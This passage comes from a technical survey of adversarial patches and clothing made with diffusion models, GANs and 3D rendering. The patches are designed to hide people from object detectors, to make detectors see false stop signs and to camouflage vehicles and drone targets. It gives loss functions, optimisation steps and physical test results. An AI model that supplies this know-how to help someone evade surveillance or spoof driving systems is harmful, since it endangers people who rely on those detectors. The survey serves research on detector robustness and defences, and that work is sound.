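| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 31.96 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 13.36 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 26.34 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 15.48 |

By these figures, the diffusion patch is weaker on three of the five. But another table in the same paper gives 19.34 for YOLOv4, which would make the diffusion patch stronger on three. The two tables also differ slightly on YOLOv3-tiny, and the paper doesn't explain either difference.

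Chen and colleagues also printed patches of 23 by 23 and 33 by 33 centimetres, stuck them on cardboard and filmed people holding them two to three metres from a phone. They report a 75 per cent success rate indoors against YOLOv3. In these videos the detector labelled the patch itself as a cat. According to the paper, detectors don't recognise the GAN's Pomeranian as a dog, although people do. The cat label is some evidence that the picture has the usual features of a cat, but weak evidence about how it looks to a person.

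### Changing the noise and the empty prompt

*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the starting noise and the encoding of the empty prompt, while keeping Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the encoding of the real prompt, "a dog, 8k", frozen. The researchers propose that the space of all dog pictures contains a region where people still see a dog but detectors go wrong. Heavily noised pictures all look alike, so it should be easier to move from an ordinary dog to one that fools detectors at that stage than among finished pictures.

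AdvLogo changes the noise in the frequency domain. The Fourier transform rewrites the latent as a sum of waves that each span the whole grid, so changing one wave changes every number a little. The program changes each wave in the direction that lowers the detector's confidence, then converts the waves back into a latent and denoises it in 20 steps. The transform loses no information and allows any latent that a direct search could reach, but it changes the effect of limiting how far each number can move. AdvLogo allows the two components of each wave to move by at most 30. In a latent of 16,384 standard normal values, the typical size of a wave is √16,384, or 128. If every wave used its full allowance, the average change per latent value would be about 30 · √2 / 128, or a third of the noise's usual size. The starting latent therefore stays fairly close to the kind of noise the model was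 trained to denoise. Patches from a direct search over the latent are visibly worse in the paper's examples.

The empty prompt is an unusual target, but it is worth attacking because the guidance formula amplifies changes to its prediction. With w = 7.5, the formula becomes 7.5 · n(prompt) − 6.5 · n(empty), so a small change in the prediction for the empty prompt changes the final prediction by 6.5 times as much. The text that fixes the subject stays the same. AdvLogo alters the empty prompt only at the noisiest level, the first step of denoising. It traces the gradient through that step and uses the constant-noise shortcut for the rest.

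An ablation shows how the two changes combine. All the patches came from attacks on YOLOv2, and the last column averages six other detectors.

| What the search changes | mAP, YOLOv2 | Mean mAP, other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52 | 73.92 |
| Empty prompt only | 61.40 | 71.70 |
| Starting noise only | 39.82 | 55.42 |
| Both | 37.60 | 44.13 |

The empty prompt has little effect alone. Combined with the noise, it improves transfer by 11 points but barely improves the attack on YOLOv2, which suggests that it leads the search to a different picture more than it fits the patch to one detector.

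Miao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with each of seven detectors as the target. Each cell gives the mAP on the target detector, followed by the mean mAP on the other six.

| Detector under attack | Conventional | GAN | AdvLogo |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 / 39.52 | 38.05 / 62.04 | 37.60 / 44.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 / 58.19 | 55.39 / 58.19 | 43.01 / 46.92 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 / 39.27 | 72.53 / 65.01 | 33.08 / 49.52 |
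| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50 / 59.03 | 57.58 / 50.32 | 22.51 / 44.52 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 / 51.43 | 70.10 / 59.28 | 18.66 / 40.76 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.62 / 28.78 | 44.13 / 55.44 | 38.93 / 54.93 |
| SSD | 15.10 / 51.54 | 63.81 / 69.35 | 48.02 / 54.43 |

AdvLogo beats the GAN patch on every detector, but only narrowly on Faster R-CNN. It also transfers better than the conventional patch from three of the seven detectors. The GAN patch scored 57.58 on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with the 8.67 that Hu and colleagues reported. Miao and colleagues must have used different settings or a different run, and their GAN patches are so weak on some detectors that an unoptimised picture of a dog would do about as well. AdvLogo's advantage over the GAN patch is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table. AdvLogo also got better scores than the GAN patches from a program trained to rate the beauty of pictures.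 The paper reports only digital tests.

### Changing the finished latent

A later method changes the latent only after denoising is finished. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attack re-identification systems, which search footage from several cameras for pictures of the same person. They train a network that takes a photograph of the person and outputs a vector, add this vector to the finished latent of a generated picture, and decode the sum into a patch. The denoising network and the decoder stay frozen, and a penalty limits the size of the vector.

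The gradient goes only through the decoder, so this method takes less compute to train than the others. Once trained, the network makes a patch for a new photograph in one pass. But the denoising network does not remove anything unnatural in the vector. Only the decoder and the penalty keep the picture looking natural, and a decoder will turn an unusual latent into an unusual picture.

The table gives the retrieval mAP, which is high when the system ranks the right person's pictures first. The researchers trained the patches against OSNet, a small re-identification network, and tested whether they transferred to ResNet-50.

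| Patch | OSNet (white-box) | ResNet-50 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 72 |
| Random | 75 | 68 |
| Unconstrained | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Naturalistic | 5 | 43 |

The naturalistic patch lost little of its strength on the network it was trained against, but most of it on the other network, where the first match was still the right person 87 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without a patch. Claudel and colleagues suggest that requiring a natural look leaves the patch less room for features that transfer between networks. That is plausible, but the unconstrained patch is a surprising baseline, because patches rarely work as well on an unfamiliar network as on the one they were made for. All of these results are digital.

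The survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed describes two more places to intervene, both from attacks on image classifiers. AdvDiff adds the attack's gradient to the diffusion model's prediction during denoising, so each step moves the image slightly towards one the classifier gets wrong. The other method runs an ordinary pixel attack and uses a diffusion model after every update to make the image look more natural. Neither method needs a stored patch that has to stay intact through the whole process.

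### Is a diffusion model easier to use than a GAN?

*Diffusion to Confusion* claims that diffusion models need less careful tuning than GANs and avoid mode collapse, in which a GAN learns to produce only a few kinds of picture. Chen and colleagues also make the claim about mode collapse, and add that GANs are unstable to train.

Neither paper measured how varied its patches are. A proper test would run both methods from many random starting points and compare how much the finished patches vary in appearance and score. The claim also fits the GAN method poorly, because mode collapse happens during training and Hu and colleagues started from a GAN that was already trained. Their search may well be limited to what BigGAN learned, but that limit comes from BigGAN's small latent space and its list of classes. A text prompt clearly helps here, because it offers far more subjects than ImageNet's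 thousand classes.

The complaint that GAN patches are hard to get right has some support. The GAN patch's score varied a good deal with the starting vector, and Miao and colleagues got a far worse score for the same method than the published ones. However, Lin and colleagues list only the best results available and give no spread between runs, so their paper doesn't show whether diffusion is more consistent.

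Diffusion attacks still need tuning, but mostly of different settings. They need a restart level, and they fail if it is set near either end of its range. They also need a prompt, a negative prompt, a guidance scale and a starting picture worth keeping. Kong, Liang and Ren write that the choice of text and guidance scale directly affects the result and needs careful thought. Changing a few words in the prompt can have a large effect. In AdvLogo, changing "a dog, 8k" to "a tree, 8k" worsened the mean transfer score from 44.13 to 54.00, and replacing "8k" with "portrait" in the dog prompt worsened it to 48.99. However, the number of denoising steps hardly affects the patch, and anyone can read and rewrite a prompt, unlike a list of 120 coordinates.

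Diffusion has not made the patches much stronger either. On YOLOv4-tiny, Lin and colleagues' diffusion patch scored 8.45 and Hu and colleagues' GAN patch scored 8.67, where lower is better. That difference is far smaller than the GAN's variation between runs. When the patches were made on INRIA photographs and tested on MPII, which shows people in everyday activities, the GAN patch did better, at 0.51 against 2.38. When they were made on MPII or on both collections together, the diffusion patch did better in every comparison.

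Other teams found diffusion and GAN patches about equally effective. Wang and colleagues tested patches made for YOLOv4-tiny on four sets of photographs, and the GAN patch hid people slightly more often on all four. It hid 78.9 per cent on INRIA and 73.4 on MPII, against 75.0 and 73.3 for the diffusion patch. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an AP for people of 71.23 with the diffusion patch and 73.48 with the GAN patch, both without a defence, while a conventional patch lowered it to 33.89. The papers do support an improvement in appearance, as most viewers in the survey by Lin and colleagues found the diffusion patches more natural than the GAN's.

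## Generated patches from prompts, user images and scenes

A diffusion model can generate an image of almost any subject an attacker chooses, but searching for a version that works as an attack changes the image, and the final patch may no longer show that subject. This matters most to attackers who want a particular picture, such as a mascot, or a pattern that suits one place.

### Starting from a user's picture

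An attacker who starts from an existing picture needs to find the inputs that make the diffusion model reproduce it, a step called inversion. The program runs the DDIM rule backwards, so each step mixes the estimated picture and noise at a higher noise level. The result is approximate because each step needs the network's prediction for the noisier picture, but the program only has the prediction for the cleaner one. In the earlier one-pixel example, the network predicted noise of 0.9 and a value of 1.0 became 0.804. If the network predicts 0.8 from 0.804, the reversed step gives 0.963 instead of 1.0.

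With a guidance scale of 1, such errors stay small. At the usual 7.5, the guidance formula pushes each step away from the path recorded during inversion, and the model produces a different picture. In BadPatch, first titled DiffPatch, Wang and colleagues correct this with null-text inversion, a technique from image editing. The program inverts the picture at a guidance scale of 1 and stores the latent at every step. It then denoises at 7.5, adjusting the encoding of the empty prompt at each step until the latent is close to the stored one. The starting latent and the adjusted encodings together reproduce the picture almost perfectly. AdvLogo also alters the empty prompt, but does so to strengthen the attack.

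The attack then changes only the half-noised latent, moving each value by at most 0.5, which is half the standard deviation of fresh noise. To protect the subject's outline, the program uses a mask to replace everything outside the subject with a plain colour before the inversion and to block changes there during the search. Without the mask, fine details of the subject became visibly distorted. The user supplies the picture and the mask, and a captioning model writes the prompt.

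BadPatch also replaces the usual loss, which uses only the highest-scoring box in each photograph. That box may belong to someone without a patch, and then its score gives little guidance for the search. The new loss averages the scores of all boxes that overlap a labelled person, and training was steadier with it.

Wang and colleagues strengthen the attack by feeding the finished patch back in as the starting picture and repeating the process. To measure how this affects the picture's subject, they have GPT-4o, a language model, describe the original picture, then use CLIP to compare the patch with that description.

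| Detector | People hidden, one round | People hidden, two rounds | Similarity, one round | Similarity, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

The second round is not worthwhile on Faster R-CNN, where it hides only 1.2 points more people but lowers similarity by 12 points. The main results come from two rounds. The similarity score also measures only whether the patch still matches a description, so a patch could score well with a different dog from the one a user wanted on their shirt, which the user may not accept.

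The controls are more informative than those in most work on naturalistic patches because they include the source picture before optimisation. Each figure is the share of people in the INRIA dataset that the detector missed.

| Detector | BadPatch made for it | Source picture | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 70.4% | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 79.1% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| YOLOv5s | 69.9% | 35.0% | 15.5% |
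| YOLOv7-tiny | 33.5% | 18.4% | 13.5% |
| YOLOv12s | 63.7% | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.5% | 23.3% | 17.3% |
| DETR | 46.5% | 33.6% | 34.4% |

On YOLOv5s, the ordinary picture already hides twice as many people as the grey control does, so comparing against grey alone would overstate what optimisation adds. On DETR, a transformer-based detector, optimisation adds only 13 points.

Wang and colleagues report that their patch beat the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues by 10.1 points on YOLOv4-tiny, but that conventional patch was made for YOLOv2. T-SEA, a conventional patch designed to transfer between detectors, is a fairer comparison because it was also made on YOLOv4-tiny. It hid 61.1 per cent of people from YOLOv10s and 62.1 per cent from YOLOv12s, compared with 27.8 and 21.0 per cent for the BadPatch made on YOLOv4-tiny. Custom shapes also make patches slightly less effective.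 Random noise in an irregular outline hid fewer people than noise in a square of equal area on ten of eleven detectors.

The team also released AdvT-shirt-1K, a set of 1,131 photographs of people wearing nine printed designs. Twenty volunteers posed alone and in groups in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, an underground station and a shopping mall. Labels mark every person and patch, so others can use the photographs to test patch defences. All nine designs come from one method, so a defence trained to find them may miss patches of another kind.

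### Matching the surroundings

Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, let the place decide what the patch shows. Someone describes the setting in a prompt, such as "a picture full of leaf-like green colors" for a forest, and the program searches over Stable Diffusion's starting noise. Without further limits, the patch drifted away from the prompt. The method, PG-ECAP, therefore minimises

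L = L_attack + 5 · L_prompt + 0.1 · L_latent

L_prompt is one minus the average cosine similarity between the network's current cross-attention maps and those of the first picture. These maps record how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word. L_latent is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the change in the finished latent. It is about 0.01 for a change of 0.1, 0.98 for a change of 2, and only slightly higher for a change of 3. The term therefore discourages small changes but does little to limit further change in a value that has already moved far.

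PG-ECAP lowered mAP on INRIA to 27.09, averaged over six detectors, compared with 28.69 for the DAP patch of Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 34.24 for the GAN patch and 66.02 for a plain grey patch. DAP was stronger on three of the six detectors. Changing the prompt weakened PG-ECAP only slightly. On YOLOv5, mAP was 16.00 with the leaf patch and averaged 19.9 with patches made from desert and ocean prompts.

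The team showed ten people T-shirts from nine methods against a green natural background and asked them to rate how consistent each was with the environment, from 1 to 7. PG-ECAP averaged 5.56 and the next best method 3.00. This is the right question for measuring fit, but the comparison favours PG-ECAP because only it had a prompt for that background. Its leaf print was likely to score higher there than a dog print. The team also filmed the shirt, covered in the repeated pattern, in a lobby, in a hallway, in a wood and on a lawn. The detector missed the wearer in 93 to 96 per cent of frames in each place, but participants rated the shirt's fit only against the green background, not in the lobby.

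In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues attack image classifiers with a conditional GAN. They describe it as taking a real image and a chosen label as input, but in the published algorithm the generator receives a seed patch, and the image only determines where the patch goes. A second network identifies the part of the image that matters most for the chosen label, and the program pastes the patch there. The loss rewards the chosen label and penalises distance from the seed, both in pixels and in a network's features.

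With patches covering 8 per cent of the image, the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on six classifiers. With patches at random positions, success ranged from 9 to 88 per cent. These figures may be unreliable because the paper defines its success measures in two incompatible ways. The attack is also supposed to be black-box, but its training follows the gradient of the victim's output, and the paper doesn't explain how an attacker would obtain that gradient.

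Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people judged that it blended into the scene without unnatural colours. This rule combines fit and naturalness in one yes-or-no answer. The patches are also placed without regard to fit, since the spot that matters most to a classifier may not be one where people expect a sticker. All the tests were digital.

### Asking for a stop sign that doesn't look like one

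Patches can be made without using a detector. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) prompted text-to-image models for stop signs while changing the features that people rely on, as in "blue stop sign" or "square stop sign". They altered shape, colour, text and pattern, separately and together, and made 50 images for each combination. They then tested whether five detectors found stop signs in the images.

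These patches are meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, while the earlier ones hide people. Success rates for the two kinds of attack can't be compared, because even a grey rectangle hides people to some extent but almost never produces a false stop sign.

The table gives the average detection rate over the five detectors. The last row shows how many of 82 online viewers said the picture contained a stop sign.

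| Images | Plain "stop sign" prompt | Text changed | All four features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 95% | 82% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 68% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 88% | 32% |
| Viewers, DeepFloyd IF images | 56% | 7% | 8% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise that detectors accepted 88 per cent of signs with changed text as stop signs, while 93 per cent of viewers did not. But a sign with the wrong word can still be a red octagon, so the detectors' response is not very surprising. The viewers may also have been strict, since only 65 per cent of them said yes to photographs of real stop signs. They judged only three images for each prompt, all of which had already fooled at least one detector. Viewers may also still find an image odd, such as a blue square, when they say it is not a stop sign.

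The last column is better evidence, and its rates vary widely. With all four features changed, YOLOv3 found a stop sign in 60 per cent of the DeepFloyd images and YOLOv5 in none. The supplement to *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports average detection rates of 3 to 47 per cent for fire hydrants and 9 to 53 per cent for horses, depending on the image model.

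Sato and colleagues also printed 11 images on ordinary paper and showed them to a parked Tesla Model 3, whose display showed a stop sign for eight of them (73 per cent). They had picked images that scored highly on other detectors, so this is not the rate for a typical image. The effect was less reliable at other distances, and they doubt that it is an immediate danger to a fast-moving car.

### Real streets and oblique views

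A sign that fools a detector when shown alone may fail in a street scene. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted the images released by Sato and colleagues onto a black background and then into photographs of streets. Detection rates were generally lower in the street photographs. One patch scored 0.80 in one scene, and the detector missed it in another. In six driving scenes, images with all four features changed succeeded only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, averaged over YOLOv5, YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR.

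MAGIC uses language models to fit a patch to a photograph of the scene. One writes the prompt, another chooses the location and size, and a third stage runs the detector and suggests changes. A separate language model scores how natural the patch looks in the scene, from 0 to 1, but its instructions mention only location and size, so a strange picture on a billboard could score well.

This loop reached 79 to 91 per cent in the six scenes. When Xing and colleagues removed parts of it, they found that the detector's feedback was essential:

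| Parts in use | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writing only | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| Prompt writing and placement | 5.33% | 5.00% |
| Prompt writing and detector feedback | 45.00% | 50.00% |
| Everything | 80.66% | 84.00% |

Prompt-made signs also mostly lose their effect when viewed away from the front, as Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AngleRoCL*. A flat sign seen from 60 degrees to the side appears half as wide. Adding "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the prompt made the results worse. They instead added a new word to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary using textual inversion, which learns an encoding for a made-up word and leaves the model unchanged. The encoding is normally learned from a user's photographs, but they learned it using a detector.

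At each training step, the program generates a sign from a prompt containing the word, warps it to one of nine horizontal angles up to 75 degrees either way, and runs YOLOv5 on the result. The loss is 10 · max(0.8 − c, 0), where c is YOLOv5's confidence that the image contains a stop sign. Views that score above 0.8 add nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the angles that score lower. After 50,000 steps, anyone can use the word in a new prompt without further optimisation.

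The table gives the success rate averaged over viewing angles and five detectors.

| Patches | Digital, up to 90 degrees | Printed, up to 70 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 23.79% | 28.37% |
| Prompt with the learned word | 36.02% | 51.75% |
| MAGIC's generator | 26.26% | 22.72% |
| MAGIC's generator with the learned word | 32.51% | 65.86% |

The printed test left out the steepest angles, which partly explains its higher scores. It used 25 matched pairs of patches for each comparison. The learned word helped most on YOLOv5, the detector used to train it. Directly optimising a patch's pixels worked well at the training angles and on the training detector but poorly elsewhere, so restricting the search to one word seems to have prevented overfitting. Ji and colleagues note that they trained on only nine angles, all in the horizontal plane.

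### Does the generative prior supply the attack?

In the person-hiding attacks, the generative prior mostly limits the search. In the stop-sign attacks, it may also supply part of the attack, because some images fool detectors that were not used to make them. Sato and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict the right label but mean nothing to a person. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such patterns. When all four features of the stop signs were changed, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on them fell from 93 to 78 per cent, and the other's from 93 to 61.

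The 17-point gap fits their explanation. But the second classifier still recognised most of the images, so much of what identifies them is probably not hidden. The generated pictures may still show a flat panel with lettering on a post beside a road, which people also associate with stop signs. The test failed on horses because the second classifier could not recognise even normal images. Sato and colleagues accept that their experiments don't settle the cause.

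They found some evidence against one simple explanation, that the image model and the detector had memorised quirks of the same training photographs. They split three small image collections in half and trained generators and classifiers on either the same half or different halves. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, though large models trained on web photographs could behave differently.

They also ran the prompts through BigSleep, which steers BigGAN with CLIP, and detectors found stop signs in only 7.5 per cent of its images with all four features changed. Even with a plain prompt, viewers recognised the object in at most 4 per cent of BigSleep's images, so the images may be too poor for a detector to recognise. The low detection rate therefore doesn't show that diffusion models add more hidden features.

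The learned word in AngleRoCL raises a similar doubt. With all four features changed, it increased success on YOLOv5 from 6.86 to 44.50 per cent. It may have added patterns that only a detector responds to, or restored some of the look of a real stop sign. Of the words Ji and colleagues compared with it, "red" was the closest, with a similarity of only 0.11. Detection rates can't distinguish these explanations, but viewers could, by judging whether signs made with the learned word look more like stop signs than those made without it.

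## Textures for clothing and vehicles

A camera in front of a road sign records the whole pattern, but patches on people and cars drop out of view when they turn. Even before that, the camera records only part of the patch, and that part is narrowed by the angle and broken up by folds. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), who are not the group that made the GAN's dog patch, call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Covering the whole garment with copies of one patch mostly fails to solve it. The table gives YOLOv2's AP on INRIA after the team pasted different images on each person.

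| Image on each person | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Repeated random colours | 96.3 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues, whole | 35.2 |
| Piece cut at random from a tiling of that patch | 82.7 |
| Piece cut at random from the team's own texture | 36.2 |

A piece cut from the tiling contains every part of the patch but in the wrong arrangement, so the patch's centre may be split between the four corners. The rearrangement alone removes most of the attack's effect. The team's texture, AdvTexture, works wherever someone cuts it, so it matters much less which piece the camera records.

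### A cloth that works wherever it is cut

AdvTexture trains a generator to lower the detector's scores, with a smoothness penalty and a term that stops it from making the same patch every time. The generator never trains on photographs, so it supplies no generative prior, and nothing in the training favours an ordinary-looking print.

Every layer of the generator is a convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position, so any piece of the cloth is statistically like any other. During training, the generator turns a 9 by 9 grid, with 128 numbers at each position, into a square of 324 by 324 pixels, and a larger grid produces a larger cloth.

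After training, the program freezes the generator and searches for the best input, a 4 by 4 tile of 2,048 numbers that repeats across the cloth. At each step it cuts a 9 by 9 window from a random place, wrapping around the tile's edges. Because some windows cross the joins between tiles, the finished cloth has no weak seams. Random pieces from the generator, without this search, gave an AP of 47.0. The same wrap-around search on pixels, without a generator, gave 66.4.

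The team printed the texture on polyester cloth, and a tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from it. Three people turned in a slow circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, giving 192 frames per garment. Success rates here are averages over nine confidence thresholds.

From straight in front or behind, the T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 almost every time, but it did worse from the side, where little of its cloth shows. A single conventional patch worked only from the front, and tiled patches stayed below 50 per cent at nearly every angle. Over a full turn, success was 89.3 per cent for a dress, 77.1 for a T-shirt and 28.7 for a skirt, against 9.2 for random colours. Success clearly depended heavily on how much cloth was in view. It also fell with distance, from 79.1 per cent at 1.6 metres to 25.7 at 7 metres for the T-shirt. A T-shirt made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 93.0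 per cent of the time on that detector and 61.7 on YOLOv2, but one made for YOLOv2 had no effect on Faster R-CNN.

### From a flat map to a body and back

AdvTexture needs no model of the body because it trains on flat squares pasted onto photographs. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which tests such clothes against defences, therefore treats AdvTexture's training as essentially a patch attack. A program that designs a pattern for a particular surface has to work out where each part of the pattern appears from each direction, which it usually does in five steps.

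1. The program starts with a 3D model, usually a mesh, which is a surface built from small flat triangles.
2. A surface map, or UV map, lays the triangles out on a flat image, much as a sewing pattern lays out a shirt. This flat image is the texture, and each corner of each triangle has a fixed position on it.
3. The program picks a camera position and lighting at random and renders a picture. For each pixel, it follows the line of sight to the nearest triangle, finds the matching point on the texture and reads the colour there.
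4. It places the rendered person or car in front of a background and runs the detector.
5. It traces the loss back through the detector to the rendered pixels, and from each pixel to the point on the texture that supplied its colour.

For example, suppose a line of sight meets a triangle whose corners lie at (10, 10), (20, 10) and (10, 20) on the texture. If the meeting point has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three corners, it corresponds to the texture position (13, 12). If the light there is at 0.8 of full strength, raising the texture by 1 raises the rendered pixel by 0.8, so the texture receives 0.8 times the pixel's gradient. A differentiable renderer calculates this gradient as well as the picture. A point in the armpit receives almost no gradient because it is rarely in view. A point visible from several directions receives a gradient from each, and the program changes its colour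 in the way that helps most on balance.

The loss itself is the standard objective, with rendering in place of pasting.

A car body keeps its shape, but clothes shift and crumple. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, found that one surface map isn't enough to simulate this. A tailor needs a map that preserves distances so that the printed pieces fit together, but the two sides of a seam may lie far apart on that map. If the program warps it to imitate moving cloth, colours cross the gaps between pieces, and parts of the back appear on the sleeves.

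The team therefore made a second map by gradually pulling matching edges together until the seams closed. To imitate a shift in the cloth, the program finds a point from the sewing map on the joined map, moves it slightly, and reads the colour at the corresponding place on the sewing map. It also bends the mesh. In the physical test, clothes designed without these deformations hid their wearers from Faster R-CNN in 19.27 per cent of frames, compared with 85.94 per cent for clothes designed with them. Clothes with random camouflage never hid their wearers. Simulating the cloth's deformations therefore made more difference than the rest of the method.

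### Camouflage by construction

The 2023 AdvCaT clothes use the blocky digital camouflage sold as everyday fashion, a print that normally covers a whole garment. A dog's face may look natural on the front of a T-shirt, but few people would wear a shirt covered in dogs' faces. The method doesn't need to penalise patterns for differing from a reference picture, because the search can only arrange a fixed list of colours in blotches.

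Each colour has its own control points, scattered over the texture. If dᵢⱼ is the distance from a pixel to point j of colour i, the pixel takes colour i with probability

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σₖ wₖ, where wᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ / α)

For example, take a pixel that is 1 unit from the only green point and 3 units from the only brown one. Its probability of being green is 88 per cent when α = 1 and 98 per cent when α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which divides the cloth into polygons called a Voronoi diagram. A further penalty pushes points of the same colour apart so that the polygons don't become tiny.

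Each pixel needs exactly one colour. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each colour's probability and picks the colour with the largest total, so each colour's chance of being picked equals its probability. This hard choice has no useful gradient, so during the search the program replaces it with a soft blend of the colours that does, a method called Gumbel-softmax. The printed cloth uses the hard choice.

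The program adjusts the control points and, to a degree set by λ, the random numbers, from not at all at λ = 0 to completely at λ = 1. The attack was weak when λ was small, so moving the blotches is evidently not enough. With λ = 1 the attack was strong but the print looked strange, and the team settled on 0.7. In AdvCaT, a stronger attack thus makes the print look less natural, as with the penalty methods, although the palette stays ordinary at every setting. Different palettes all gave success rates above 97 per cent against Faster R-CNN in simulation. Viewers rated the T-shirt nearly as natural as some with common prints.

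Hu and colleagues also showed that earlier success rates depend heavily on what counts as a miss. Tests usually count a person as detected only if a predicted box overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector draws a box around just the top 30 per cent of a person, the overlap is 0.3 and the attack counts as a success, even though anyone watching the screen would know that someone is there. The table gives simulated success rates in per cent against Faster R-CNN, and its column headings give the overlap required for a detection.

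| Print on the clothes | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues, tiled | 69.3 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| GAN patch, tiled | 42.5 | 43.7 | 67.4 |
| AdvTexture | 1.4 | 21.7 | 99.98 |
| AdvCaT | 95.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |

By this test, AdvTexture mostly makes the detector draw inaccurate boxes rather than no boxes. The physical tests of AdvTexture used the 0.5 threshold, so their results probably overstate how well it hides people. The physical test of AdvCaT used 0.1, which makes it harder for an attack to count as successful.

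In that test, three men in AdvCaT T-shirts and trousers turned a full circle three metres from the camera. The 85.94 per cent success rate is an average over the whole turn, so the clothes must have worked from most directions, failing over a total of only about 50 degrees. The rate was 86.46 per cent indoors and 85.42 per cent outdoors, and it stayed above 61.5 per cent at distances under four metres. In simulation, the pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 92.22 per cent of the time on Mask R-CNN, a closely related model, but only 28.21 per cent on YOLOv3.

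### Newer clothing and the view from a drone

*AdvTiles* (2026) builds camouflage from small learnable tiles and refines both the detail inside each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. It replaces the mesh renderer with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs. The attack's success rate averaged 86.2 per cent over several detectors. The team also made clothes with the pattern and tested them at different distances and angles.

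*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothes designed to hide people from drones. A diffusion model generates the texture, and the program renders it on moving bodies at several sizes, with lighting estimated from the background photograph. One penalty pulls the colours towards military palettes such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. Another keeps the local contrast close to a target, since real camouflage is neither flat nor speckled. Someone has to weight the palettes for the intended place, so the clothes suit one type of setting.

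Training at several sizes helped most, raising success against Faster R-CNN from 58.96 to 93.02 per cent. The success rate was nearly the same at every overlap threshold from 0.01 to 0.5, so the boxes disappear rather than move. This is surprising because the published loss uses the detector's confidence only in a yes-or-no test, which has no useful gradient. As written, that loss could move boxes off a person but not lower their scores, so the program presumably used something more.

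The comparison with earlier adversarial clothes needs caution. In Yan and colleagues' tests, AdvCaT succeeded only 3.64 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN, compared with 99.21 per cent in its own simulation. Varied poses may defeat it, or the researchers may not have reproduced it well. When they made their own texture using YOLOv8 instead, an earlier rendering attack called UV-Attack beat it on five of eight detectors, although their paper claims a consistent advantage.

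The simulated camera also stays between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 20 metres away is only about 6.5 metres higher than its target, so training includes no near-overhead views. For the physical test, a drone filmed one person in a printed long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers from changing angles and distances. Yan and colleagues report that the clothes remained effective, but describe no control with ordinary camouflage.

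### Vehicles with a familiar picture

For vehicles, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, combined rendering with two ideas about attention. One is that different networks tend to produce similar attention maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributes to its label. An attack that disturbs one network's map may therefore work on others.

The program renders a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, computes the map for the correct label and finds each connected region where the values exceed a threshold. It then minimises

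L_d = (1 / K) · Σₖ Gₖ / (N − Nₖ)

where K is the number of regions, Gₖ is the sum of the values in region k, Nₖ is its number of pixels, and N is the number of pixels in the whole map. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one region of 20 pixels, each with a value of 0.9. The loss is 18 / 80, or 0.225. If the region breaks into two of 5 pixels with values of 0.5, the loss falls to 2.5 / 95, or 0.026. The program therefore prefers maps whose hot areas are small, weak and scattered.

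The other idea is to start the pattern from a familiar picture, such as a smiling-face sticker, on the theory that people find a decorated car less odd than a distorted one. A penalty keeps the texture close to this picture and preserves its outlines, because people recognise things largely by shape. With the published setting, the penalty for a change on an edge is 81 times as large as for the same change elsewhere. The team only asked people to recognise the picture and rate how natural it looked, and did not test whether it suppresses human attention, as the method's name suggests.

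One version in the ablation keeps the appearance penalty but drops the attack, which makes it a useful control. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers on the simulated car, in per cent. The program used a different network, ResNet-50, to compute its attention maps.

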